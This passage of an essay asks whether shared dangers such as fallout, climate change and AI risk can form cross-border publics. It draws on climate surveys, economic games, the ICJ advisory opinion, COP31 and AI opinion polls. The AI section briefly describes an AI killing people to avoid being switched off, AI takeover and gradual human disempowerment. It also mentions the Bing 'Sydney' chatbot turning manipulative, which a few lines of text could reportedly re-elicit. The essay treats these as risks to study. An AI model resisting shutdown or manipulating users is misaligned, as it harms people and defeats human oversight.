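The Peoples' Climate Vote 2024 was a survey for the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP). The University of Oxford (2024) reports that more than 73,000 people in 77 countries answered 15 questions, in 87 languages. Pollsters called random mobile numbers, so they missed people without a phone. They found that 80 per cent wanted stronger climate action from their governments, and 86 per cent wanted countries to put aside their geopolitical differences and work together on climate change. Among the large emitters that UNDP lists, support for stronger action ranged from 66 per cent in the United States and Russia to 93 per cent in Italy.

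A few months later, Americans elected Donald Trump, who withdrew the country from the 2015 Paris climate agreement, as he had promised. Many of Reagan's voters had similarly supported a nuclear freeze that he opposed. People can sincerely want a policy and still care more about other things when they vote.

### The 26-point gap

Andre's respondents guessed, on average, that 43 out of 100 of their fellow citizens would give 1 per cent, but the true figure was 69. The average guess was too low in all 125 countries. Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when many people hold a view but wrongly believe that few others share it.

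Suppose 69 of the 100 households in a village would help pay for a flood wall if they expected at least 50 households to pay. Each of them guesses that only 43 will, so none pays. When the collection box stays empty, they conclude that their neighbours don't care about floods. These households know about the danger and are willing to help, but they haven't told each other. This is one way a lack of communication can keep a public from organising.

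In the survey, people whose guess about the share of others willing to contribute was one percentage point higher were 0.46 points more likely to say they would contribute themselves. If the guesses caused the willingness, closing the 26-point gap between the guesses and the true figure would make about 12 more people in every 100 willing to pay. But generous people tend to assume that others are generous too, so the willingness may have caused the guesses. In that case, telling everyone the true figure would change less.

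The gap is also limited as evidence about a global public, because the interviewers asked people about their own compatriots and their own government. A Canadian who learns that most Canadians would pay still does not know whether most Indians would. The interviewers also did not ask whether she would accept a climate policy if Indians outvoted her.

### Exposure and blame

If Beck was right that disasters can change people's norms, one might expect people to want more climate action in countries where more of them have lived through floods and fires.

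Cologna and colleagues tested this with answers from 71,922 people in 68 countries. They used a model to estimate what share of each country's population was exposed to each of seven hazards, such as river floods, heatwaves and tropical cyclones, over the past few decades. They checked whether support for five climate policies was higher where exposure was greater. For five of the seven hazards, exposure made no detectable difference. Support was higher in countries with more exposure to wildfires and, unexpectedly, lower in countries with more exposure to heavy rain. Both results disappeared when the researchers accounted for each country's size and how many of its people believed in climate change.

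Blaming climate change for extreme weather was a much better predictor of support for climate policies. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated how much climate change had increased the impact of extreme weather in their country. The average rating was 3.8, and people who gave higher ratings supported climate policies more. *Political affiliation impacts climate attention and choice beyond extreme weather exposure* found that people in the United States who blamed climate change for extreme weather also paid more attention to information about carbon emissions than to information about money, relative to people who did not. Their actual exposure to extreme weather made no significant difference. Republicans blamed climate change less than Democrats did.

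This fits Dewey's emphasis on tracing a harm to its source. A farmer who loses his crop in a drought may want irrigation, cheaper insurance or a better government, but not necessarily less coal burned in another country. Cologna and colleagues caution, however, that causation could run the other way, because people who already want climate policies may be more likely to attribute a storm to climate change. Exposure may also matter even when people don't blame climate change. Among those who saw little connection with it, support was higher in countries more exposed to droughts, floods and wildfires.

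The exposure figures have weaknesses too. They are for whole countries, so we can't tell which respondents had been in a flood. Nearly everyone in every country had been through a heatwave, so exposure to heatwaves varied little between countries. The study is good evidence that living in a country highly exposed to climate hazards doesn't by itself make people support climate policy, but weaker evidence about whether a family's support changes after its own home floods.

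### A game with a shared loss

People who agree about a danger and its cause may still fail to prevent it, because each would like the others to pay. Experimenters have studied this by giving small groups real money and a common threat.

*The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) describes a game in which six people each start with €40. In each of ten rounds, they can put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reaches €120, they all keep the money they have left. If it doesn't, they may lose it all. The experimenters set the chance of losing at 90 per cent for some groups, 50 per cent for others and 10 per cent for the rest.

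Suppose all six players have given €2 in each of the first nine rounds. The fund holds €108 and each player has €22 left. They need €12 more in the last round and have to choose at the same time. If they all give €2 again, they reach the target and keep €20 each. If one player gives nothing and nobody makes up the difference, the fund stops at €118. With a 90 per cent chance of losing it, that player's €22 is then worth €2.20 on average. He does best if he gives nothing and somebody else gives €4, but if two players hope for that, all six will probably lose their money.

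Half the groups reached the target when the chance of losing was 90 per cent, one in ten when it was 50 per cent, and none when it was 10 per cent. Giving nothing was reasonable at a 10 per cent risk, because a player who did so would keep €36 on average, against €20 if everyone paid a fair share. The 90 per cent result is more worrying, because half the groups failed even though success would have left everyone far better off.

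### When nobody knows where the edge is

The players in that game knew exactly how much they had to collect. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) examines what happens when players are unsure of the amount. The 400 participants, students in Magdeburg, Germany, played in groups of ten and were not told that the game had anything to do with the climate.

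Each student had €31 and could contribute up to 20 poker chips. The first ten chips cost 10 cents each and the other ten cost €1 each. Every chip contributed paid 5 cents to each member of the group, much as cutting emissions benefits everybody a little. But if the group contributed too few chips in total, each member lost €15. In some groups the students knew that the threshold was 150 chips. In others they knew only that it was between 100 and 200, with every value equally likely, and a spinning wheel picked it after they had chosen.

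| What the students do | Threshold known to be 150 | Threshold between 100 and 200 |
|---|---|---|
| All do what is best for the group | 15 chips each; everyone gets €32.50 | 20 chips each; everyone gets €30 |
| One of them breaks ranks in the most profitable way | He gives nothing and gets €22.75 | He gives only the ten cheap chips and gets €38 on average |
| Nobody gives anything | Everyone gets €16 | Everyone gets €16 |

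When the threshold is known, a student who holds back brings disaster on the whole group and loses nearly €10 himself. He can trust the others because they are in the same position. When the threshold is unknown, each extra chip above 100 lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. The student who buys the chip spends €1 and gets back 20 cents, made up of 15 cents from the lower risk and his 5-cent return. The group gets €2, but nine-tenths of that goes to the other students.

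The students could announce a target for the group and pledge an amount before they paid. With a known threshold, 18 of 20 groups avoided disaster, and the other two failed because one student in each gave much less than he had promised. It didn't matter whether they knew how large the loss would be. With an unknown threshold, disaster was certain in 16 of 20 groups and at least 80 per cent likely in the other four, all of which lost when the wheel was spun. Where only the threshold was uncertain, students pledged an average of 158 chips per group and contributed 77.

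These students knew about the danger and its cause, and they could tell each other what they intended to do. Of the items on Dewey's list, they lacked only an agency that could hold people to their pledges, and they could manage without one when they knew the threshold.

The game resembles climate change in that the dangerous threshold is uncertain. Barrett and Dannenberg cite an estimate that puts the critical level of carbon dioxide for the great polar ice sheets between 350 and 550 parts per million, and the air already holds more than 420. Governments have a target of limiting warming to 1.5°C, but nobody thinks that 1.49°C is safe and 1.51°C is catastrophic, so each government can tell itself that its own share won't make the difference.

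Better science might help if it narrowed the range of possible thresholds enough. If the threshold in the students' game could lie only within a span of 10 chips, each expensive chip in that span would cut the risk by 10 percentage points and be worth €1.50 to the person who bought it. In Barrett and Dannenberg's *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, groups tended to cooperate when the uncertainty was small and fail when it was large. Talking can help too. In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, letting players tell each other how they felt about how the game was going improved the results, even in culturally mixed groups. It had no effect on the real free riders, but it kept the others from giving up when the fund fell behind.

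Students playing for €31 may behave differently from governments, which meet every year and so have more chances to punish a country that cheats. Barrett and Dannenberg suggest changing the game. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, restricted trade with countries that stayed out, so joining became worthwhile for each country once it expected others to join.

### Children on strike

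In August 2018 Greta Thunberg, who was fifteen, sat down outside the Swedish parliament instead of going to school. By March 2019 pupils were striking in more than a hundred countries, and organisers counted over a million of them on one day. In a week of protests that September they counted more than seven million people of all ages. Organisers usually overestimate turnout, but even half that number would make these protests among the largest in history.

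The strikers are a better example of a new public than most of the nuclear campaigners, because many were too young to have belonged to an earlier one. Established groups such as Greenpeace did help by supporting the September marches, much as experienced petitioners had helped in Japan in 1954. The strikers' grievance also set them apart from other environmentalists, because they expected to live with the consequences for longer than anyone else and were mostly too young to vote. The pandemic then closed the schools, which made it hard to continue the school strikes.

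In 2021 Germany's Constitutional Court ruled partly in favour of young people who had challenged the country's climate law, among them Luisa Neubauer, a leader of the German school strikes. The court found that the law said too little about how emissions would be cut after 2030. The judges reasoned that if Germany used up most of its emissions budget by then, the young would have to accept drastic limits on their freedom later. Parliament tightened the law within weeks.

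People from Bangladesh and Nepal had also brought a complaint. The court was willing to consider whether Germany owed them protection but found that it hadn't failed in any such duty. The argument that won the case didn't help them because it concerned restrictions that future German laws would impose on people living in Germany. The young Germans would have to obey those laws, but the Bangladeshis and Nepalis, though affected by climate change, would not. This is close to the difference between the all-subjected and all-affected principles.

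### A hundred people by lottery

Nobody can hold a world election on the climate, but a small sample of the world's population can be chosen by lot, as the organisers of the Global Assembly did in 2021. They picked 100 places at random, giving crowded places a higher chance, asked local groups to find candidates there, and drew one person from each place. The hundred met online for several weeks, with interpreters, and some of them presented a declaration at that year's UN climate conference in Glasgow.

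The assembly shows that people who share no language, and in some cases can't read, can discuss a common danger and agree on a text. That counts against the view that democratic discussion needs a national community. But none of the participants had to close a mine or raise a tax afterwards. Governments had not promised to act on the declaration, and they mostly didn't.

The lottery also raises the problem of unequal stakes. With 100 seats for nearly 8 billion people, each seat represents about 79 million people. China and India can each expect about 18 seats. Vanuatu, a Pacific island state with roughly 330,000 inhabitants, would get a seat in about one of every 240 assemblies. This is fair if everyone has the same stake. But people who may lose their villages to the sea face the same difficulty as the Icelanders, with far more at risk than a bank's debts.

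### From a classroom in Vanuatu to The Hague

In 2019 a class of 27 law students at the University of the South Pacific in Vanuatu started a campaign that didn't depend on large numbers of people. They wanted to get climate change before the International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court. Only certain UN bodies can request the court's advice, so the students had to persuade a government, which then had to persuade other governments.

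Vanuatu took up the idea of asking the International Court of Justice what international law requires states to do about climate change. In March 2023 the UN General Assembly agreed without a vote to put the question to the court, with more than 130 states as sponsors. Nearly a hundred states spoke at the hearings. In July 2025 the judges unanimously advised that states have a legal duty to prevent significant harm to the climate, under general international law as well as the climate treaties. A state that breaks this duty may have to stop what it is doing and, if somebody can show a sufficient causal link, pay for the damage.

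The poisoned river's kidney patients lost their case on that condition. The court accepted that the link between one country's conduct and the harm is harder to establish for climate change than for local pollution, but said it was not impossible, noting that scientists can work out each state's share of total emissions. In Beck's vocabulary, this was a small change in the relations of definition, because a large emitter could less easily say that nobody can prove anything.

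The opinion isn't binding, but the campaign comes closer than anything else in climate politics to meeting the five conditions for an organised public. It also gives Wendt some support, because the students reached the International Court of Justice through the votes and diplomats of states. If Vanuatu had still been a colony, as it was until 1980, they would have had to start with the British and French governments.

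### Antalya

The annual climate conferences are the agency that could act on these shared consequences. The thirty-first, COP31, took place in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026 and ended without an overall agreement. It had the largest attendance ever, with 124,611 people registered for the official negotiating zone, according to Daily Sabah's *COP31 adopts 46 climate decisions as Türkiye secures $26B*.

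The dispute was about whether the final text, the Antalya Pact, should repeat a 2023 promise to move away from fossil fuels. Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026) reports that the last draft acknowledged that temperatures would overshoot 1.5°C but did not mention fossil fuels. The European Union, Panama, the Marshall Islands and others rejected it.

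Accounts differ on who was to blame. *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026) reports that many developing countries were prepared to adopt the pact despite its faults, and that the EU threatened to walk out. Hürriyet Daily News's *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock* cites sources in the Turkish presidency who said that Saudi Arabia had accepted a mention of fossil fuels, after which the EU objected to passages about trade. In a statement carried in Down To Earth's *Fractured outcome at COP31 as rich nations block progress on key issues* (2026), the Delhi think tank Centre for Science and Environment blamed rich countries for blocking progress on money, but also said that Saudi Arabia and Russia had objected to a separate decision on cutting emissions. All of these accounts may be partly true, since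 a text that needs everyone's consent can fail for several reasons at once.

Decisions at the UN climate conferences need every government's consent because governments have never agreed on a voting rule. They would have to adopt such a rule by consensus, so any government that wants to keep its veto can block it. In Antalya, an agenda item on how the conferences make decisions also ended without agreement and will return next year.

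A majority vote would not necessarily have produced a stronger pact, because if as many countries were ready to adopt it as Chatterjee and Kung suggest, they might well have approved the version without fossil fuels. The veto that oil exporters are often accused of abusing also protected the Marshall Islands. In 1954 the Marshallese could only petition the UN, but now they have a state and a seat, and with allies they can block a text they consider worthless, though they still can't get the one they want.

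Governments agreed on dozens of smaller matters, so the failure was less complete than the headlines suggested. Hürriyet Daily News reports 36 agenda items and Daily Sabah 46 decisions, presumably because they counted different things. In one of these agreements, governments decided who will run the Adaptation Fund, which helps poorer countries prepare for a hotter climate, and gave developing countries a majority of its 17 board members. Another fund, for loss and damage, had received 176 requests from 119 developing countries for a total of about $2.8 billion. In Dewey's terms, the people who run these funds are officials with a common interest to look after. People who live in fear of other countries' nuclear weapons have no comparable officials.

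Down To Earth reports that governments pledged about $50 million to the Adaptation Fund, which is seeking at least $1.2 billion for 2026 to 2029. If 69 per cent of the world's households gave 1 per cent of their income, they would raise hundreds of billions of dollars a year. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the people who told Gallup they would pay may have been thinking of solar panels in their own town, while the fund spends its money in other people's countries. But whether they would pay for projects in other countries matters to whether they belong to one public.

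### Communities of climate risk

In 2013 Beck and the sociologists Anders Blok, David Tyfield and Joy Zhang suggested that climate change was creating what they called cosmopolitan communities of climate risk. They borrowed from the historian Benedict Anderson, who had described nations as imagined communities. A Frenchman will never meet most other French people, but he pictures them as companions, partly because they read the same newspapers. Perhaps people who expect the same floods could come to picture each other similarly across borders. They offered this as a research programme rather than a finding.

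Anderson's comparison helps rebut the claim that strangers can't form a community, since every nation is full of strangers. It also sets a high standard, because people have paid taxes for their nations for generations and have died for them. If a community of climate risk couldn't get its members to pay for each other's sea walls, it would exist only in the imagination.

Something like such a community does exist among the law students, island governments, lawyers and school strikers who worked for the ruling in The Hague. They were thousands of miles apart and many never met, yet they worked for years on a common cause. But most of them were on the same side, and the people who produce the danger are missing. Beck's community of risk was supposed to include them along with those who suffer from it.

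The two groups overlap less than talk of a shared planet suggests. The economist Lucas Chancel estimated that the highest-emitting tenth of humanity produced 48 per cent of emissions in 2019, while the lowest-emitting half produced 12 per cent. The average person in the top tenth therefore emitted 20 times as much as the average person in the bottom half. The rich can also buy protection, as Curran said of risks in general, and they seem less eager to pay for prevention. In the richest fifth of the countries in Andre's survey, 62 per cent of people said they would give 1 per cent of their income, compared with 78 per cent in the poorest fifth.

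Something similar happens in the laboratory. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* reports an experiment in which players of Milinski's game began with between €20 and €60, and the burden fell unfairly on those who had less. *When Fairness Is Not Enough* also describes poor players who contributed more than their share, presumably because they could not risk the group failing. A group can reach its target this way, but it would be odd to call that solidarity when the people with the most to spare are holding back.

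People also disagree about who should pay for cutting emissions. In Antalya, a Ghanaian minister, Zanetor Agyeman-Rawlings, complained on behalf of the African negotiators that the draft had one generic sentence on a just transition, the help that workers and poorer countries will need when they give up fossil fuels. Developing countries also objected to the EU's carbon border charge, which makes importers pay for the emissions from producing goods such as steel. Economists like Barrett and Dannenberg have good reasons to recommend trade measures, which make free-riding expensive. But a steelworker in India may lose his job because of the charge, and he had no more say in that decision, made in Brussels, than the people of Vanuatu had in Europe's burning of coal.

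## Whether AI risk is the kind of danger that forms a public

The philosopher Toby Ord has contrasted nuclear weapons, a secret technology that a few powerful actors control and that could cause sudden disaster, with climate change, which results gradually from everyone's choices. AI could resemble either, depending on what goes wrong.

### Sudden and slow catastrophe

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024), quotes Ord's comparison and draws a similar distinction between two kinds of AI existential risk. An existential risk is the possibility that humanity will die out or decline beyond recovery. On the decisive hypothesis, a superintelligent AI system causes this through an abrupt, large-scale event. On the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions weaken society until one more shock makes it collapse permanently.

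In the best-known decisive scenario, a thought experiment popularized by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, somebody tells a superintelligent system to make as many paperclips as possible. The system kills everyone, because people might switch it off and because their bodies contain material for paperclips.

Kasirzadeh's accumulative scenario takes place in 2040. People have lived for years with convincing fake videos, hacked household devices and constant surveillance, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack blacks out parts of three continents. Markets crash and riots break out. Years of disinformation have left people so distrustful that governments can't restore order, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

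*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slow catastrophe that need not involve a collapse. It argues that governments serve their citizens partly because they need them to pay taxes, work in offices and join the army. States funded by oil need their citizens less and tend to be less responsive to them. If AI systems did most of the work, every government could be in that position. People could lose influence over the economy and culture for similar reasons, even if each AI system did what its owner asked. They might still vote and buy things, but neither would have much effect on what happened. In the worst case, they could no longer get food or energy.

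The table compares fallout and warming with a sudden AI catastrophe and with this slow loss of influence. The AI columns describe what the dangers would be like if they are real, which some experts doubt.

| | Fallout, 1954–63 | Warming | Sudden AI catastrophe | Slow loss of influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who causes it | A handful of governments | Billions of people, very unequally | Probably one of a few developers | Developers and everyone who replaces people with AI |
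| Who is exposed | Nearly everyone, especially children | Everyone, especially poor people | Everyone | Nearly everyone, probably workers first |
| Who gains | The governments testing bombs | Users of fossil fuels, especially rich ones | Developers and users, until it happens | Owners and customers, and at first many workers |
| How visible the harm is | Invisible, but measurable in milk and teeth | Visible as weather | Invisible beforehand | Partly hidden by prosperity |
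| Whether people can trace it | To bomb tests, but not for each illness | To emissions, with some difficulty | Perhaps to one system, but too late | With great difficulty |
| How fast it comes | Over years | Over decades | Too fast for people to organise once it starts | Over years or decades |
| Whether people can learn from a first disaster | Yes | Yes, though much of the damage lasts | Not if it kills everyone | Yes, while they still have influence |

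### Few developers, many users

A sudden catastrophe would probably begin with one of the few organisations able to build the most capable systems. The Czech philosopher Petr Jedlička writes in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that seven large technology companies and a handful of other corporations control leading AI research. People who wanted to restrain this work would know where to start, as the opponents of bomb tests did.

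The slow loss of influence would have many more causes. Suppose two accountancy firms each employ 100 people. One replaces 60 of them with AI and cuts its prices. The other wants to keep its staff but loses clients until it does the same. The clients only wanted a cheaper audit. Kulveit and colleagues expect such competition throughout the economy, and they expect those who resist to eventually lose out to those who don't. A public that wanted to stop the process would, like Dewey's indebted farmers, have to restrain many of its own members.

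People everywhere would be exposed in both cases. In the slow version, though, people who live on wages would presumably lose influence before shareholders in the companies that sell AI, so the people best placed to slow the process down might be among the last to suffer from it.

### Losing influence without noticing

Imagine a clerk who loses her job when her employer closes its local office. She appeals against a tax bill, and the council rejects her appeal in a letter that nobody there can explain. Her son spends his evenings talking to an AI companion. She may well feel she has less and less control over her life, but she could blame her employer, the council, her son or the government. This would be a good example of Dewey's point that many consequences are felt without being perceived.

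Kulveit and colleagues think it far from certain that people would notice what was happening and join together to stop it, partly because the economy could grow quickly while people's influence over it shrank. In their simplified model, wages rise as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before automation is complete. A worker who judged AI by her pay would have no reason to object until it was nearly too late.

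People's loss of influence is also hard to measure, because no society has ever run without human labour. Kulveit and colleagues suggest recording AI's share of national income separately from the shares of labour and capital, and counting how many major company decisions AI systems make. Such figures could give the public evidence of this danger, as the strontium in baby teeth did for fallout. But decisions are harder to count than strontium is to measure, because people could disagree about who made a decision when a manager simply accepts an AI system's advice.

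Delay would also make it harder for people to respond, which it didn't do in the 1950s, when parents could collect signatures just as well with strontium in the milk. If machines can do people's jobs, a strike loses most of its force, and a government with enough AI surveillance might stop a protest before it began. By the time people traced the loss of their influence to its source, they could lack the means to reverse it.

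Jedlička thinks accounts like these underestimate people. He objects that Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, describes only the feedback that makes matters worse and leaves out the protest and conflict that could slow or redirect AI. He expects society to change abruptly because people anticipate very powerful AI, whether or not anyone builds it, much as a false rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail. He calls this a "social singularity". The idea resembles Beck's claim that an anticipated catastrophe can transform politics before it happens.

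The objection is partly right, since a society that never reacted would be unlike any in history. But it is a little unfair to both papers, because Kasirzadeh mentions citizens resisting surveillance and governments responding with more of it, and Kulveit and colleagues give reasons why resistance might fail. Neither paper shows that resistance would fail, but Jedlička, who expects mobilisation to provoke counter-mobilisation, doesn't show that it would succeed.

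### Small disasters as warnings

If a sudden catastrophe kills everyone, nobody will be left to form a public. If it leaves survivors under the control of an AI system, they will presumably have no agencies through which to act. A public could therefore prevent this kind of catastrophe only by organising in advance, which is difficult if, as Beck thought, shared expectations of catastrophe usually come from catastrophes that have already happened.

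Smaller disasters might provide the experience people need. If an AI system shut down a country's hospital computers for two days and several hundred patients died, people elsewhere could see that a more capable system might do much worse, and demand controls while there was still time. Such warnings seem reasonably likely if developers improve their systems step by step and release imperfect versions to the public.

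Two other features of AI could make it easier for a public to form. There are few developers, so people would often know which company to hold responsible. People in different countries, such as Kenya and Canada, may also be exposed to the same product. Users of a chatbot already know which product they are using, whereas flood victims in two countries have to learn from scientists that their floods may have a common cause. If the hospital system were sold worldwide, patients in other countries would have an immediate reason to ask whether their own hospitals used it.

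Something like this has happened on a very small scale. In early 2023 people using Microsoft's Bing chatbot found that it could become volatile and manipulative and call itself Sydney. They published their conversations, and newspapers reported them. Like the parents of St. Louis, the users had produced evidence that the developer didn't control. Kulveit and colleagues say that companies now usually modify their products to prevent such behaviour.

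But Kulveit and colleagues add that a few lines of text could still bring out similar behaviour in a model from another company. Companies may remove the part of a problem that the public sees and leave the rest, as governments did when they moved bomb tests underground. Sydney is also a poor guide to the worst dangers. A nuclear war would release enormous quantities of the strontium found in children's teeth, but a chatbot's rudeness is not obviously a mild form of the behaviour that would lead to an AI takeover. An incident works best as a warning if the same fault, in a more capable system, could cause the catastrophe.

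In an accumulative catastrophe, the incidents that warn people would also be part of the damage. Every convincing fake video alerts people to the danger of fakes, but it also gives them a reason to distrust genuine videos. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, people have had years of such warnings by the time the power fails, and the distrust they have learned makes it harder for them to act together.

### Doubts, benefits and rivals

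People trying to organise a public around AI would face disagreement about how likely a catastrophe is. Jedlička notes that prominent AI scientists, including Yann LeCun, Ilya Sutskever, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, range from highly optimistic to highly pessimistic. Warning incidents may do less to settle this disagreement than people hope.

Suppose one expert thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that people will lose control of AI, and another thinks the chance is 0.1 per cent. An AI system then does something alarming. Both experts agree that this was three times as likely if people are going to lose control as if they aren't. The first expert should now put the chance at 25 per cent and the second at about 0.3 per cent. The incident has made both of them more worried, but the first still has far more reason than the second to want AI development to stop.

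People who worry about AI also disagree about which harms matter. Kasirzadeh describes a 2023 interview in which Hinton said that the concerns of Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher, were different from his and not as "existentially serious". Campaigners against biased or intrusive AI may therefore compete for attention with those trying to prevent extinction. Kasirzadeh hopes that the accumulative hypothesis can bring them together, since it treats the harms that worry the first group as possible steps towards the catastrophe that worries the second. That would create a larger public, although some campaigners might reasonably object that discrimination is bad enough whether or not it leads to extinction.

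AI's benefits are a further obstacle, since many people want AI, whereas nobody wanted strontium in their milk. AI can offer patient teaching, cheap advice and company to people who can't easily get them elsewhere. Kulveit and colleagues report that a growing number of people describe AI systems as close friends, and that some are trying to reduce the stigma of intimate relationships with them. Campaigners for restrictions on such systems would be asking these people to give up something they value now to prevent a harm they may never have noticed. Dewey expected publics to form around new devices only after they had become part of ordinary life, when giving them up would be hard. As with the microbe, poor people might also have the most to lose from a ban.

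Rivalry between states could divide people much as it did over the bomb. According to Jedlička, the United States government regards leadership in AI as essential to its military dominance, and China is spending heavily on AI research, partly for military purposes. An American who fears what China would do with powerful AI may want American companies to hurry, while one who fears that nobody could control such a system has good reason to want those companies restrained. The same person may have both fears, and which policy they favor then depends largely on which fear is stronger.

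In the slow version, a country has less reason to hold back alone. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a country that kept people in charge of its army and economy might fall behind one that handed more power to AI. Its citizens could understand the danger and still decide that avoiding it alone would put them at too great a disadvantage.

Developers also hold much of the evidence about what their systems can do. Scientists could measure fallout in milk bought from a shop. Outsiders can test a chatbot after its release, but they need the company's help to examine an unreleased system or the company's records of what went wrong. This gives developers considerable control over the relations of definition, including what counts as proof of danger. Developers have a financial motive to oppose some kinds of regulation. Governments could require them to publish more of this evidence, and a few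 large companies should be easier to regulate than billions of people who burn fuel. But a government that regards AI as a weapon may prefer to keep the evidence secret.

### Who defines the danger

Even with all the evidence, experts would still have to decide what counts as a catastrophe. In *Democratising Risk*, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp (2024) object that a narrow group has been making this decision in humanity's name. When they first circulated the paper in 2021, they worked at research centres in Oxford and Cambridge that studied such risks, so they were criticising their own field.

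They mainly criticize what they call the techno-utopian approach. Its supporters hope that technology will lead to longer and richer lives, perhaps for beings who are no longer quite human. They want as many happy lives as possible and give the distant future enormous weight. Bostrom's definition of existential risk accordingly includes a permanent failure to reach an advanced level of technology. Many people would probably accept a future in which humanity lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without much new technology, but on his definition that would be an existential catastrophe, as would a nuclear war that killed everyone.

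Cremer and Kemp give some evidence that this outlook is unusual. In one survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the broad family of moral theories that the approach belongs to. A 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association found that 90 per cent were men, though its members aren't necessarily the people who study existential risk. Cremer and Kemp also point out that the field is concentrated in a few elite universities and around San Francisco, and that very rich donors pay for much of it.

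Experts' outlook can affect what they recommend. Cremer and Kemp note that Ord considered AI the largest existential risk of the next hundred years, yet recommended research into safe AI rather than delaying or stopping AI development. They suspect that people who see a future without advanced technology as a catastrophe will be reluctant to consider doing without it. They also fear that governments will use the threat of extinction to justify emergency powers, as the United States used the nuclear threat to justify secrecy and to let the president order a nuclear attack alone. They want citizens' assemblies to judge the experts' recommendations, partly because they think ordinary people are often more cautious than their governments.

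One reply is that experts usually warn of a danger before most people notice it. Physicists warned about the bomb when most Americans approved of it, and chemists had to find strontium-90 in milk before parents could worry about it. No public could have elected these scientists, because no public existed until somebody had noticed the danger. If AI researchers had to wait for permission from everyone their work concerns, people might learn of the danger only from the first disaster.

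This is a good defence of the experts' right to warn people, and Cremer and Kemp could accept most of it. They grant that nearly everyone would probably want to avoid extinction. Someone who warns that an AI system might kill everybody doesn't need an unusual philosophy to explain why that would be bad.

Their objection is stronger against warnings about the slow loss of influence. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome in which people stay rich and safe but no longer direct the economy, and they call this an enormous loss of human potential. Someone who mainly wants good health, a quiet life and time with her family might think it a fair exchange, especially if she never had much influence over the economy. Experts can tell her how likely this future is and whether she could change her mind later, but they have no special authority on how much she should mind.

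The reply also works less well for AI than for fallout because a warning about AI is harder to check. If a chemist finds strontium in milk, a laboratory that distrusts her can test a sample. An AI researcher who says there is a 10 per cent chance of extinction can publish her reasons, but no laboratory can measure that probability. People deciding whether to give up a useful technology because of her estimate can fairly ask to hear from researchers whose estimates are much lower.

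## Evidence of a public forming around AI

People will ask to hear from both the worried and the unworried researchers only if they have some interest in AI. By 2026, pollsters had asked people in dozens of countries what they thought of AI. The results seem to contradict each other, mostly because the pollsters asked different questions.

### What people tell pollsters

Pew Research Center's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (2026) covers 37 countries. Interviewers asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life made people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Across the countries, a median of 37 per cent were more concerned, and a median of 41 per cent felt both equally. Israel was the only country where more people were mainly excited than mainly concerned.

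*Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) describes a Gallup poll that seems to show the opposite. In 34 of its 37 countries, more adults felt positive about AI than negative. But a clerk who likes her chatbot and fears for her job could tell Pew that she is equally concerned and excited, and tell Gallup that she feels positive. People often hold both attitudes. In Ipsos' *The British reserve* (2026), an average of 50 per cent of respondents across 32 countries said that products using AI made them nervous, and 51 per cent said that such products excited them.

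People in richer countries are more worried about AI, especially its effect on work. Pew Research Center's *Concerns about AI are especially widespread in high-income countries* (2026), which draws on interviews with more than 41,000 adults outside the United States, reports that a median of 55 per cent in high-income countries expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, against 36 per cent in middle-income countries. More people in middle-income countries weren't sure (34 per cent against 22), and 28 per cent there had heard nothing about AI. This uncertainty explains only a little of the gap, which shrinks from 19 percentage points to roughly 16 if we leave out the people who weren't sure.

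People who have heard more about AI are not always more afraid of it. In Germany, 26 per cent of those who had heard a lot about AI were mainly concerned, compared with 41 per cent of those who had heard little or nothing. But in about half of the countries surveyed, people who had heard a lot were more likely to expect job losses.

*Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) used 2024 surveys in 29 countries, where about six in ten adults worried that AI would take over many jobs. Differences between countries accounted for only 5 to 7 per cent of the variation in people's attitudes, so a person's nationality is a poor guide to what they think. This is more promising for a cross-border public than if opinions had divided along national lines. The 5 to 7 per cent probably slightly understates the differences between countries, because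 careless or random answers also count as differences between people in the same country.

### Concern, priority and action

People can be concerned about AI and still consider other problems more important. In June 2025, the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI risk, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents considered AI a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment.

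A 2026 poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, by the research firm Public First, found more urgent concern about AI. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* reports that just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security. Many described AI "taking control" as a major source of anxiety. Concern about AI may have risen in a year, but the two polls covered different countries, and people asked about the next five years are more likely to name dangers they expect to grow.

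Social Europe's *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (2026) reports a spring 2024 survey in which majorities in all 11 countries surveyed wanted an independent authority to monitor and regulate generative AI, which produces text and images. Support was strongest in Britain, at over 80 per cent, and weakest in Italy and South Korea, at about 60 per cent.

When asked whom they trust to regulate AI, people often choose their own government. Pew Research Center's *Do people trust China, the U.S. or the EU to regulate AI?* (2026) covers 12 mostly middle-income countries. In half of them, people trusted their own country to regulate AI more than they trusted China, the United States or the European Union. Of those three, China was the most trusted, with a median of 43 per cent. A year earlier, in a different set of 25 countries, the EU was the most trusted of the three and China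 the least, and again most people trusted their own country. The interviewers asked about particular countries and the EU, so the results don't show how many people would prefer a world body.

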